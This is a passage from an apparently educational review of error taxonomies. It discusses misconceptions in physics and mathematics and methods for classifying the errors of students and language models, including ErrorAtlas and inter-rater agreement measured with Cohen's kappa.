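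The formula misses some cases of the error because it assumes that independent parts add up. Suppose two cakes need 40 and 30 minutes in an oven with room for one. They take 70 minutes altogether, but someone who forgets that they share the oven says 40. The formula gives 70 − 40 − 30 + 0 = 0, even though this person has wrongly treated the baking times as independent.

Structural misframing also includes errors in which a solver omits part of the problem. Once the tank is half full, the pipe alone would raise the level to 5/6 in an hour, the drain alone would lower it to 1/3, and both together bring it to 2/3. The interaction is 2/3 − 5/6 − 1/3 + 1/2 = 0. The solver who ignores the drain has therefore left out the drain's own effect, not an interaction in this sense.

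### Reasoning about circuits one component at a time

Electric circuits make the error easy to see because a change in one place can alter the current everywhere. Suppose a 12-volt battery drives a current through a 4-ohm resistor and then a 2-ohm resistor in a single loop. The current is the voltage divided by the total resistance, so it is 12 ÷ (4 + 2) = 2 amps. A student who considers each resistor alone calculates 12 ÷ 4 = 3 amps for the first and 12 ÷ 2 = 6 amps for the second.

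Both divisions are correct, and both answers would be right if each resistor had its own connection to the battery. In a single loop, however, the resistors share the 12 volts, with 8 across the first and 4 across the second. The same current must pass through both resistors, so the two answers contradict each other. A teacher can ask how 3 amps could go into a wire and 6 come out. A student who sees the problem at once probably applied a familiar formula without thinking about the loop, while one who sees nothing odd is more likely to misunderstand the circuit.

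Physics-education researchers use the term "local reasoning" for considering one point in a circuit and ignoring the rest. McDermott and Shaffer (1992), in *Research as a Guide for Curriculum Development*, asked university students to rank five identical bulbs by brightness. One bulb had a battery to itself, two shared a battery in a single loop, and two had separate connections to the same battery. The lone bulb and the two with separate connections are equally bright, and the two in the loop are equally dim. Only about 15% of the students ranked them correctly. Many assumed that a battery supplies the same current whatever it is connected to, which would mean that two bulbs with separate connections each get half the current and are dimmer than the lone bulb.

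A related error is sequential reasoning, which David Shipstone described in *A Study of Children's Understanding of Electricity in Simple DC Circuits* (1984). Pupils who reason this way take account of the other components, but they follow the current round the loop and expect a change to affect only what comes after it. If a lamp sits between two resistors, they think that changing the first will alter the lamp's brightness but changing the second won't.

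Changing the second resistor in the 12-volt circuit can distinguish the two errors. If its resistance increases from 2 to 8 ohms, the current falls to 12 ÷ 12 = 1 amp throughout. A student who treats each resistor separately will still give 3 amps for the first one. A student who reasons sequentially may have correctly calculated 2 amps before the change, but will say that the first resistor still carries 2 amps because the current passes through it before reaching the second.

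Sequential reasoning could also count as a misconception, since it rests on a false belief about how current behaves. The two labels are compatible because the belief explains why the student pictures the circuit wrongly. The belief is more useful for a teacher to know, because correcting the picture of one circuit may not help with the next if the student still thinks that current can't be affected by components further along.

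### Reading a fraction as two whole numbers

A fraction's value depends on the ratio of its numerator to its denominator, but pupils may treat the two separately. A pupil who adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the numerators and the denominators gets 2/5 instead of 5/6. The sums 1 + 1 and 2 + 3 are correct, but the result is smaller than 1/2, one of the fractions being added.

In a review that *MalruleLib* (2026) uses as a source, Ni and Zhou (2005) call the tendency to apply ideas about whole numbers to fractions "whole-number bias". Such errors can be common. In 1978, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, asked 13-year-olds to estimate 12/13 + 7/8 and offered 1, 2, 19 and 21 as answers. Both fractions are close to 1, so the best estimate is 2, but only 24% chose it. Another 28% chose 19, the sum of the numerators, and 27% chose 21, the sum of the denominators.

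Some of the pupils who chose 19 or 21 may only have been looking for a sum they could do, so their answers don't show what they thought a fraction was. In *The Development of Students' Understanding of the Numerical Value of Fractions*, Stafylidou and Vosniadou (2004) had 200 students aged 10 to 16 put fractions in order and justify their answers. The explanations fell into three broad groups, and in the most basic, students treated a fraction as two independent numbers. A pupil with this view might say that 1/4 is larger than 1/3 because 4 is larger than 3.

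Adding the tops and bottoms of fractions is the right method for a different question. A player who scores with 1 of 2 shots and then 1 of 3 has scored with 2 of 5. A pupil who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 may therefore know how large each fraction is but have picked the wrong procedure. Asking whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 would help to distinguish this from a misunderstanding of fractions. If the pupil says "less" and is troubled by it, the wrong procedure is the more likely cause. If the pupil says "more" because 2 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2, the pupil is reading each fraction as two separate numbers.

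### Squaring a sum

Seventeen of Orton's 110 students left out the middle term, 6ah, when they expanded 3(a + h)². This is a form of the common error of writing (a + b)² as a² + b². Orton saw "a strong possibility" that the errors were structural, because the students may not have understood how to expand a squared bracket. That classification is reasonable under Donaldson's broad definition of structural errors, but it doesn't settle whether the students had the wrong idea of the square of a sum or just used the wrong rule.

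The error can be a mal-rule, as when someone who always squares each term expands (x + 5)² as x² + 25. But that label doesn't identify the cause, so the same error can also fit either of the other two categories. It may be a wrong procedure choice, in which the solver borrows a rule that works for products, since (ab)² does equal a²b². Or it may be structural misframing, in which the solver thinks that a square with sides of length a + b consists only of a square of area a² and another of area b². In a square with sides of 3 + 4, the two smaller squares cover 25 of the 49 square units, and two 3 by 4 rectangles make up the other 24.

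A teacher could try to separate these possibilities with four requests, in this order:

| Request | What the response suggests |
|---|---|
| Expand (x + 5)² and (2p + q)² | x² + 25 and 4p² + q² suggest a mal-rule. Two correct expansions suggest that the original error was a slip. |
| Explain why you squared each term | "The square goes on everything in the bracket, like (ab)²" suggests a rule borrowed from products. |
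| Say whether squares of area a² and b² would exactly cover a square with sides a + b, then draw it | "Yes" suggests misframing. "No, there are two rectangles left over" suggests that the solver understands how the parts fit together. |
| Multiply out (a + b)(a + b) | Success shows that the solver has the technique. Failure suggests a knowledge gap. |

The multiplication has to come last because it produces the missing 2ab, which reveals the answer to the other questions. The drawing can also teach the solver something new, so the teacher should ask for a prediction first. Even then, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the solver had the right picture in mind while doing the algebra.

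Many solvers probably have no picture in mind, because algebra lets people rearrange symbols without thinking about what they stand for. A student who does this has no picture to misframe, so wrong procedure choice is the better label, provided the student can multiply out the brackets when asked. Without a follow-up, a teacher can safely record only the mal-rule.

### Language models and dependent parts

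When a language model misses an interaction, it may have set up the problem wrongly or set it up correctly and then miscalculated. In the circuit problem, a model that writes 12 ÷ 4 and 12 ÷ 2 has failed to represent the loop, while one that writes 12 ÷ (4 + 2) = 3 has the right setup but divides incorrectly. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to reason, makes this distinction in its error taxonomy. A "modeling error" is an incorrect formalization, such as a wrong equation, and a "calculation error" occurs in an otherwise correct setup. But a missed interaction might also count as a "constraint error" or a "prompt misinterpretation", so counting only modeling errors could miss some cases.

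Probability problems can reveal this error because one event often changes the chance of another. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They averaged 96% on 50 standard textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers, where the best result was 84%, by ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking. A lack of basic technique probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the 20 problems contain various traps, so the 59% average doesn't specifically measure how well models handle dependence.

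The study's altered Monty Hall problem, in which several models wrongly advised switching doors, allows a closer look. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which is the one that the contestant wants. The contestant picks a door. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, then opens one of the other doors that has a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both do. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. How likely this was depends on what the contestant had picked:

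| Behind the contestant's door | Chance of picking it | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely to be behind the contestant's door as behind the other closed one, and the contestant should stay. Someone who treats the host's choice as unrelated to the contestant's would see two closed doors and conclude that switching makes no difference. The models that advised switching gave the solution to the classic puzzle, so their mistake looks more like reusing a familiar solution than overlooking the dependence between the two choices.

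Heavy calculation can also cause errors that look like failures of representation. The same study found that models did worse on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice versions. It attributes this partly to more complex calculations, which models tend to avoid by relying on rules of thumb. A model that takes such a shortcut may leave out a dependence that it would have included in an easier calculation.

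One way to check is to ask first for the equations or the table of cases without a final answer, and then, in a fresh conversation, supply the correct setup and ask only for the result. A model that fails the first request but passes the second has trouble with representation. The wording must be neutral, because suggestions in a prompt easily sway models. In one study, accuracy fell by an average of 34% relative to the original scores when researchers added a wrong answer to each problem, along with another model's justification for it.

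In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tried the second half of this check by giving models the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models still failed at about the same number of discs, so knowing the method was evidently not enough for them to carry it out over many moves.

The study also included a river-crossing puzzle with constraints that depend on each other. Several clients and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no client may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. Each crossing changes who is together on both banks, and someone often has to come back, which conflicts with the goal of getting everyone across. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in this puzzle. It might have failed to keep track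 of both banks, but the researchers suggested that its training data contained few examples of the puzzle. Critics also pointed out that the versions with six or more pairs had no solution, so failures on those versions are not evidence about the models' reasoning. Asking a model to list who is on each bank after every crossing, and then to state whether any client is unprotected, would show whether the error was in tracking positions or in applying the rule.

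## How an error taxonomy is built

A follow-up question can distinguish two errors only if someone has already defined them as different. Some taxonomy builders derive their definitions from a theory, as Zehetmeier and colleagues did from Bloom's taxonomy in *Development of a Classification Scheme for Errors*. Others collect wrong solutions and group similar ones, or adapt an existing scheme. A theory can provide classes for errors nobody has seen yet, but coders may be unable to recognise some of its classes in real work. Many builders therefore combine these methods.

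### Moving between theory and observed errors

In *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops*, Eckert and Kautz (2026) classified the difficulties beginners have when reading short programs. Following a published design process, they first decided who would use the taxonomy and for what. They then chose to define its classes by the programming concept the student had failed to understand. They drew up the classes from earlier research and from their own interviews and tests, and revised them over several rounds.

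They decided against grouping similar answers, because different difficulties can lead to the same answer. In one of their examples, a program counts down from 10 in steps of 4, prints each number and stops before the count drops below zero. The table shows what students expect the program to print.

| What the student believes | Numbers the student expects |
|---|---|
| The correct account | 10, 6, 2 |
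| The program subtracts 4 before it prints | 6, 2, −2 |
| The program carries out the first round without checking the condition | 10, 6, 2 |
| Both of these false beliefs | 10, 6, 2, −2 |

Grouping students by answer would put the third student with those who understand the program. It would also treat the fourth student's answer as a new kind of error, although it combines two other errors. Starting the count at −1 would reveal the third student's error, because that student would expect the program to print −1 when it should print nothing.

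The process ends when the designers have examined a representative sample of errors and the latest round has added, merged or split nothing. Eckert and Kautz themselves judged that they had met these conditions, which shows only that the classes fit the errors they had collected. They acknowledge that the taxonomy could be overfitted to those errors, and they plan to have outside researchers use it to sort new exam answers.

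### A scheme for university mathematics

Ford, Gillard and Pugh (2019), in *Creating a Taxonomy of Mathematical Errors for Undergraduate Mathematics*, listed common errors from memory and searched first-year exam scripts for others. They sorted these errors into 22 codes in six groups. They had considered classifying errors by cause, using the psychologist James Reason's account of human error, but rejected this because one error can have several causes. When they matched their codes to Reason's causes, 19 codes had at least two causes and only the three codes for slips had one.

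Reason's account still influenced the scheme. He distinguished misapplying a good rule from applying a bad one, so Ford and colleagues have one group of errors for choosing an unsuitable method and another for using a suitable method wrongly. Correctly integrating a function when asked to differentiate it belongs in the first group, and leaving out a step while differentiating belongs in the second.

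### Adapting an existing scheme

Just, Schantong and Siegmund (2025), in *From Bugs to Breakthroughs*, classified 710 errors in Java programs by 13 university students. They used McCall and Kölling's scheme, which covers code that breaks or misuses the rules of the language. The scheme had no category for programs that follow those rules but do the wrong thing, such as reporting 4 as a prime number. Just and colleagues added two categories for these logical errors, which covered 250 of the 710 errors.

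Keeping the old categories lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones, but adding new categories changes the percentages. Simple syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon, made up 3.4% of the errors Just and colleagues found, compared with 20.5% in a 2019 study by McCall and Kölling. Leaving out logical errors, which the earlier study didn't record, raises the 3.4% to 5.2%. Much of the remaining gap probably arose because Just and colleagues examined finished assignments from students who knew that only code that compiled would receive a grade, whereas the earlier study used snapshots of unfinished work.

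### What counts as one error

To count errors, Just and colleagues ran automatic tests on each program. When a test failed, they recorded the cause, fixed it and ran the tests again until the program passed. This revealed errors that earlier errors would have hidden, much as Casey's interviewers did by helping pupils past each mistake.

A few students can dominate such a count. In the second assignment, two students made 70% of the 295 errors. A teacher planning a lesson for the whole class would learn more from the number of students who made each error.

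*InteractiveWorld* (2026), which tests AI assistants in a simulated environment, counts one error per failed attempt, the earliest mistake that "meaningfully caused the failure". This version of the first-error rule lets coders ignore a harmless early slip, but they have to judge whether the attempt would have succeeded without the slip.

### Overlapping classes and precedence

A builder also has to decide whether an error can belong to more than one class. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models interpret jokes and implied meanings, allows several labels per error, which preserves combinations such as the two false beliefs about the countdown program. *FormalRx* (2026) has 28 classes for errors in translating mathematics into a language that a computer can check, and assigns each error to only one. When several classes fit, a class for a specific type of error takes precedence over one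 that only identifies where the error occurred.

The choice of precedence rule can change the diagnosis. Suppose a solver of the tank problem with the 6-hour drain averages the two times but writes 9 ÷ 2 = 4. Under the first-error rule, this is a wrong procedure choice. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead labels a failure by the one fault whose correction would make the answer right. Correcting the division gives 4.5, which happens to be the right answer, so under this rule the error is a slip. With the 12-hour drain, averaging gives a wrong answer even if the division is correct, so fixing a slip in the division would not be enough.

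Definitions can implicitly give one class precedence over another. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a "Wrong Strategy" class for AI agents that choose an unsuitable method, and a separate class for gaps in specialist knowledge. Under its instructions, an error belongs in the knowledge class if an expert in the field would have avoided it. An expert would avoid most unsuitable methods, so the knowledge class may include many errors that were poor choices of method rather than gaps in knowledge.

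Ford and colleagues use default rules for errors that a marker can't interpret. They count incorrect algebra as a slip, because mathematics undergraduates should be able to do algebra. Writing (a + b)² as a² + b² is therefore a slip in their scheme, although Orton suspected a structural error when students made much the same mistake. Dividing by zero counts as an error of understanding, even though a student may have overlooked the possibility. Such rules help markers label errors consistently, but the number of slips then depends partly on what the taxonomy's builders assumed about the students.

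### How fine the classes should be

Eckert and Kautz merged some difficulties that earlier researchers had listed separately and split others. For example, they split the confusion between an "if … else" instruction and two separate "if" instructions. Suppose x is 5, and a program sets x to 0 if x is above 3, or else prints "small". A student who thinks the program checks x again before the "else" will wrongly expect it to print "small".

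Now suppose the program has two separate instructions, one that sets x to 0 if x is above 3 and a second that prints "small" if x is 3 or less. If x starts above 3, the program still prints "small", but a student who reads the second instruction as an "else" won't expect this. The two students need different explanations, which is a good reason to split the error class.

Fine distinctions also make a scheme harder to use, and Ford and colleagues wanted the fewest classes that would still tell students what they had done wrong. A hierarchy can provide both fine distinctions and a small number of classes. *KLEAR* (2026) sorts language models' wrong answers into 13 types and groups these into knowledge failures, application failures and other errors. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that the number of classes depends on the level of detail the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure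 how many ways there are to fail. The paper calls such categories a "noisy proxy" for the underlying failures.

### Errors that fit nowhere

Just and colleagues put errors that fit no existing subcategory into an unspecified class, and created a new subcategory when the same kind of error appeared more than twice. Of the 710 errors, 5 remained uncategorised and another 60 were labelled "unspecified logical error", so about 9% had no informative label.

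A small remainder of unclassified errors is weak evidence that a taxonomy is good. In *KLEAR*, only one of 5,808 wrong answers fit none of the types, but broad classes make such a result easy to achieve, and a single class covering all wrong answers would guarantee it.

### How ErrorMap groups errors automatically

Reading thousands of solutions by hand is slow, so in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had language models do most of the reading. They used their method, ErrorMap, to build ErrorAtlas, a taxonomy of language models' errors.

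One of their examples asks for all positive whole numbers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order, which makes three ordered triples. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three in its working but gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer. ErrorMap handles such a failure in five steps:

1. An analyst model receives the problem, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, which in this case includes limiting the size of the numbers and giving every order.
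2. It checks the wrong answer against each item on the list and quotes the relevant passages.
3. It identifies the first major error, summarises it and gives it a short label, here "Incomplete solution set".
4. A model reads the labels from all the failures in batches of up to 500 and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises the categories after each batch and reviews them at the end.
5. A model assigns each label to one category, working through 50 labels at a time. Repeating steps 4 and 5 within a category produces subcategories.

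Step 3 requires judgement about what is "major". The analyst also noticed that Gemini had stopped searching without trying 9 as the largest number. That gap came before the incomplete final answer, but it left out no solutions, because none has 9 as its largest number.

The last two steps use only the label, not the summary or the list of requirements. If a solver ignored the drain and the analyst labels the error "Wrong total", the model that assigns categories receives no information that the problem had a drain.

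### ErrorAtlas and its validation

To build ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took results from 83 models on 35 datasets, including tests of mathematics, medicine and programming. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and derived 17 error categories from them. The largest was "Missing Required Element", with 15.6% of the errors, followed by "Specification Misinterpretation", with 11.5%. On three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Computation Error" together made up 57% of the errors.

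They then checked both the labels and the categories, mostly with a second language model as the judge.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of errors that fit an informative category | 95.2% |
| Share of the analyst's error descriptions that the judge accepted | 89% |
| How often the judge preferred the assigned category to a random other one | 92% |
| Match with categories from a larger sample and a reworded prompt | 88% of the new categories matched an original one, and 88% of the originals reappeared |
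| Match with categories from a smaller sample and a smaller model | All the new categories matched an original one, but only 52% of the originals reappeared |

The 92% is weak evidence that the judge can tell similar categories apart. The judge had only two options, so guessing would have scored 50%, and a random alternative is often obviously wrong, as when a computation error is paired with an unjustified refusal to answer. A judge who had to guess whenever the alternative was one of the correct category's two closest neighbours, but was always right against the other 14, would still score about 94%.

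The labels also depended on the prompt's wording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with reworded prompts and compared 100 cases by hand. In 75, the labels differed only in scope or detail, but in the other 25 they described different errors. The overall categories can stay much the same while many individual diagnoses change, so ErrorAtlas is probably more reliable for comparing models than for explaining a particular wrong answer.

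### Letting the classes follow the errors

In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) object to recording only the first error, because later ones may also be informative. They collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models. For each solution, they gave GPT-4o the problem and the correct answer and let it describe several errors. Another model converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm used these lists to group the descriptions. One statistical measure suggested between 35 and 45 groups, a second suggested 38 and a third suggested 39. The researchers chose 39. A solution could belong to several groups.

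GPT-4o classified errors correctly 36% of the time with nine fixed categories, such as "calculation error" and "missing step", and 83% of the time with the adaptive categories. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 27% and 75%.

Sun and colleagues blame vague and overly broad definitions for the low scores. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only one fixed scheme, and clearer definitions might have raised its score. The adaptive categories also had an advantage because they were developed from a language model's descriptions of errors.

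Some of the 39 groups are more specific than anything at the top level of ErrorAtlas. "Assumed independence of overlapping events", for example, describes a form of structural misframing. Others seem to duplicate each other, such as "Misunderstanding of problem requirements" and "Misinterpretation of what the problem is asking for". *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also let a model propose categories from free descriptions, but people then looked for duplicates, unclear boundaries and overly narrow classes. People doing a similar check here might have merged the two groups.

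Adaptive categories also make it harder to compare results over time. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a model to build a taxonomy with 8 categories and 56 subcategories, and warns that rerunning the process could produce slightly different categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use fixed categories in ErrorAtlas for this reason, but plan to update them periodically.

The categories may not depend much on which model is used to derive them. *GRACE* (2026) derived eight categories from one model's criticisms of faulty reasoning, then repeated the process with a model from another company. It concluded that both models found the same kinds of error, though in different proportions. Both models could still overlook the same things, so their agreement doesn't show that the categories capture the causes of the errors.

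### Where wrong methods and misframed problems end up

The tank problem shows how descriptive categories relate to the five classes of cause. The table gives a plausible sorting of each solver's error under two of the schemes.

| What the solver does | Class by cause | Code from Ford and colleagues | ErrorAtlas category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 1/2 ÷ 1/6 = 2 | Slip | Careless error on a simple calculation | Computation Error |
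| Doesn't know the pipe's rate and stops halfway | Knowledge gap | Partial solution | Incomplete Reasoning |
| Subtracts times instead of rates | Misconception | Incorrect assumption | Logical Reasoning Error |
| Averages the two times | Wrong procedure choice | Inappropriate method | Computation Error or Logical Reasoning Error |
| Ignores the drain | Structural misframing | Does not consider all factors | Logical Reasoning Error or Specification Misinterpretation |

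A case in ErrorAtlas shows the problem with "Computation Error". A model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. It used a formula for planes in "general position", which applies only when, for instance, no two planes are parallel. These planes didn't meet the formula's conditions, and the model answered 166 instead of 48. ErrorAtlas files this under "Computation Error", although the analyst's summary identifies the unsuitable formula as the cause. The formula gives 130 for nine planes, so the model apparently also made a computation error, but only after choosing the wrong method.

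The subcategories of ErrorAtlas preserve some of this information. "Formula Misapplication Error" is one level below "Computation Error", and "Misinterpreted Problem Structure" is two levels below "Logical Reasoning Error". But a chart of the 17 main categories doesn't show either. The smaller validation run kept "Incorrect Formula Application" and "Calculation Error" as separate main categories, so the method can make the distinction at the top level, but whether it does depends on the model and the sample.

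Taxonomy builders have good reasons for describing errors rather than explaining them. Ford and colleagues argue that a marker often can't work out the cause of an error from a written solution, but can still tell the student what went wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a similar point about language models. If a model writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, which tRNA actually does, we can't tell from the output alone whether the model learned a false fact or confused the two molecules' roles.

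A category that only describes an error can be useful even when the cause is unknown. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a customer might pay for Pro only when a task involves calculation. Developers may not need fine distinctions between categories, since *The Architecture of Errors* notes that a single remedy, such as letting a model run Python code, often addresses several of them.

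This argument works only if the errors in a category respond to the same remedy. Using Python would fix the error of a solver who writes 1/2 ÷ 1/6 = 2, but not that of a solver who averages 3 and 6 when the problem requires a different calculation. A developer who counted both as computation errors would overestimate how much Python could help.

Descriptive schemes can avoid this problem without guessing at causes. *AMIR-GRPO* has a "conceptual error" class for an inappropriate theorem, formula or strategy, separate from its classes for wrong equations and wrong arithmetic. A coder can see that averaging doesn't suit the tank problem without knowing why the solver chose it. Misframing is harder to describe this way, because a solver who ignores the drain may never write down how the pipe and the drain interact. *BEAR-Bench* (2026) partly solves this by having four people write detailed explanations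 of 150 failures before a model grouped them. The explanations could mention a missing relation that a short automatic label might leave out. But the final scheme put all the reasoning errors into a single class, so anyone looking for the misframed problems would have to go back to the explanations.

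## Whether coders agree and whether their labels are right

Two coders may classify the same wrong solution differently. To measure how often this happens, researchers usually have two coders label a sample independently, using a codebook of written definitions and decision rules. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, did this with 100 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring transcripts, each containing a pupil's incorrect response. The coders chose the same label for 71 of them.

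### Allowing for chance

Some of those 71 matches would have occurred even if the raters had handed out labels at random. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agreed, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

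Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. In an example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, two raters judge cases "appropriate" or "inappropriate". If both choose "appropriate" 80% of the time, they will agree by chance on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

For the tutoring excerpts, Pₒ was 0.71 and kappa was .588. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that these figures imply:

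Pₑ = (0.71 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.30

The raters agreed on 71% of judgements, 41 percentage points above the 30% expected by chance. The largest possible gain over chance was 70 points, so kappa was 41/70 = 0.59. For the "appropriate" and "inappropriate" judgements, where chance agreement was 68%, the same 71% agreement would have given a kappa of only (0.71 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.09. The same percentage of agreement can therefore be moderately good or almost worthless, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance.

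### Three models that agreed with each other

The codebook came from Third Space Learning, a company that tutors school pupils online. It lists five reasons for a wrong or missing answer. Raters check them in order and choose the first that fits.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncertainty | The pupil expresses doubt or reports a technical problem | "I don't know" |
| 2. Misattribution | The pupil uses numbers or context from a different problem | Answers another question |
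| 3. Operator selection | The pupil chooses the wrong type of operation | Multiplies instead of dividing |
| 4. Conceptual gap | The pupil's reasoning reveals a wrong mathematical idea | Believes that 0 × n = n |
| 5. Procedural slip | The pupil carries out a correct strategy wrongly | Makes an arithmetic error |

A sixth label, "not applicable", covers excerpts with too little information for a diagnosis.

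Operator selection is a form of wrong procedure choice, and a conceptual gap is closer to a misconception than to a knowledge gap. When two labels fit an error, the rater uses the one that comes first in the codebook. Suppose a pupil must work out how many half-litre glasses a 6-litre jug will fill. The pupil expects an answer above 6, believes that only multiplication makes numbers larger, and calculates 6 × 0.5 = 3. The false belief explains the error, but the rater has to label it operator selection. The codebook also has no class for structural misframing, so a rater might record a conceptual gap for a pupil who ignores the drain in the tank problem.

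The two raters disagreed on 29 of the 100 new excerpts, even though they had already labelled more than 500 instances together while the researchers revised the codebook over about ten rounds. They settled the disagreements by going back to the transcripts and the codebook. The agreed labels were 45 conceptual gaps, 21 "not applicable", 14 cases of uncertainty, 8 misattributions, 6 operator selections and 6 procedural slips.

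Cohn and colleagues then gave the codebook, the dialogue and 17 worked examples to three language models from different companies. Each model labelled every excerpt three times, and the researchers kept the label it chose most often.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters, before discussion | .588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the agreed human labels | .524 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the agreed human labels | .559 |
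| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the agreed human labels | .597 |
| Majority vote of the three models and the agreed human labels | .568 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | .755 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 | .770 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash | .781 |

The agreement in the last three rows doesn't show that the models' labels were trustworthy, because much of it came from a shared tendency to diagnose conceptual gaps. For every other correct label, "conceptual gap" was the models' most common wrong answer. They diagnosed a conceptual gap in 61% of their judgements on procedural slips and in 35% of their judgements on excerpts that the human raters considered impossible to diagnose. All three models diagnosed one in an excerpt of the latter kind, where a pupil correctly divided 6 by 2 and began the next step, but the rest was unclear.

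A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models make. A stronger model didn't help either. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored .594 at maximum reasoning effort.

The figure for slips is imprecise because it is based on only 18 judgements, from three models labelling six excerpts. Eleven of those judgements were "conceptual gap", and relabelling one excerpt could change the percentage considerably. The same applies to operator selection, which also had only six excerpts. There is stronger evidence that the models withheld a diagnosis less often than the human coders. Each model used "not applicable" for 9% or 10% of the excerpts, compared with 21% in the agreed human labels, and the difference was statistically significant for every model.

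The gap between the two sets of kappas may partly reflect how hard the excerpts are to classify, since the models agreed with the final human labels about as well as the human raters had first agreed with each other. All three models also worked from the same instructions and examples, which may have made their answers more alike. Cohn and colleagues warn against treating either the human or the model labels as the truth when trained experts agree only modestly.

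### Why agreement is not enough

Construct validity is the degree to which a label captures the cause it names. Coders can agree perfectly on labels that lack it. For example, two markers who follow Ford and colleagues' default rule for algebra will both record a slip whenever a student writes (a + b)² as a² + b². Their kappa may be 1 even if half the students believe that the two expressions are equal.

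Disagreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose each tutoring excerpt has exactly one correct label. At most one rater can have been right on each of the 29 disputed excerpts, so the raters' average accuracy before discussion was at most (71 + 71 + 29) ÷ 200 = 85.5%. Their agreement on the other 71 excerpts doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both could have been wrong on all of them.

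*How Do I ...?* (2026), which had 11 language models and three people classify students' questions, notes that reliability coefficients measure consistency, not validity. It then compares the models' labels with the human labels. This check would reveal a bias that only the models have, but not one that the people share.

### Predicting the next error

A label that names a real cause should predict what the pupil will do on problems the coder hasn't seen. Steinle and Stacey's *A Longitudinal Study of Students' Understanding of Decimal Notation* provides some of the best evidence that labels can do this. Between 1995 and 1999, more than 3,000 Melbourne pupils in grades 4 to 10 took a short test in which they circled the larger decimal in each of 30 pairs. Many took it several times.

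Some pupils think that a longer decimal is always larger, perhaps because they read the digits after the point as a whole number. They get 4.8 and 4.63 wrong but 0.75 and 0.5 right. Pupils who think that a shorter decimal is larger do the reverse. The test had five pairs of each kind. Among 3,531 tests, the most common result was full marks on both kinds, followed by the two combinations of zero on one kind and five on the other. These three of the 36 possible combinations accounted for 72% of the tests, so a pupil's answer to one pair was usually a good guide to their answer to the next.

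The patterns also lasted. One group of pupils chose shorter decimals as larger and also said that 0.3 was larger than 0.4. Of the grade 8 pupils in this group who took another test, on average about eight months later, 40% showed the same pattern again. Only 10% to 20% of secondary pupils showed any kind of "shorter is larger" pattern at any one time, so a pupil's first result helped predict the second.

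However, a label may predict a pupil's answers without identifying their cause. In interviews, Steinle and Stacey found two ways of thinking behind the belief that 0.3 is larger than 0.4. Some pupils compared the decimals to 1/3 and 1/4, and others to −3 and −4. Both groups make the same errors on the test, so a label based on one idea would predict the other group's answers equally well.

### Follow-up questions and matched remedies

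A follow-up question can test a diagnosis if the suspected causes lead to different answers. To distinguish the two groups above, a teacher might ask whether 0.6 or 0 is larger. A pupil who thinks of 0.6 as something like −6 should choose 0, while one who thinks of it as something like 1/6 should choose 0.6. But choosing 0 doesn't show that someone is thinking of negative numbers. In a separate study, 13% of more than 500 trainee teachers chose 0, and many of them made mistakes only on comparisons with zero.

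The format of a question also affects which errors appear. Interviewers often meet pupils who read decimals backwards, so that 0.123 becomes something like 321 thousandths, but Steinle and Stacey rarely found this error on their test and suspect that the test's format doesn't prompt it. An open question can uncover faulty reasoning behind a right answer. *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) describes a student whose written explanation relied on unhelpful ideas, but who would probably have chosen the correct multiple-choice option.

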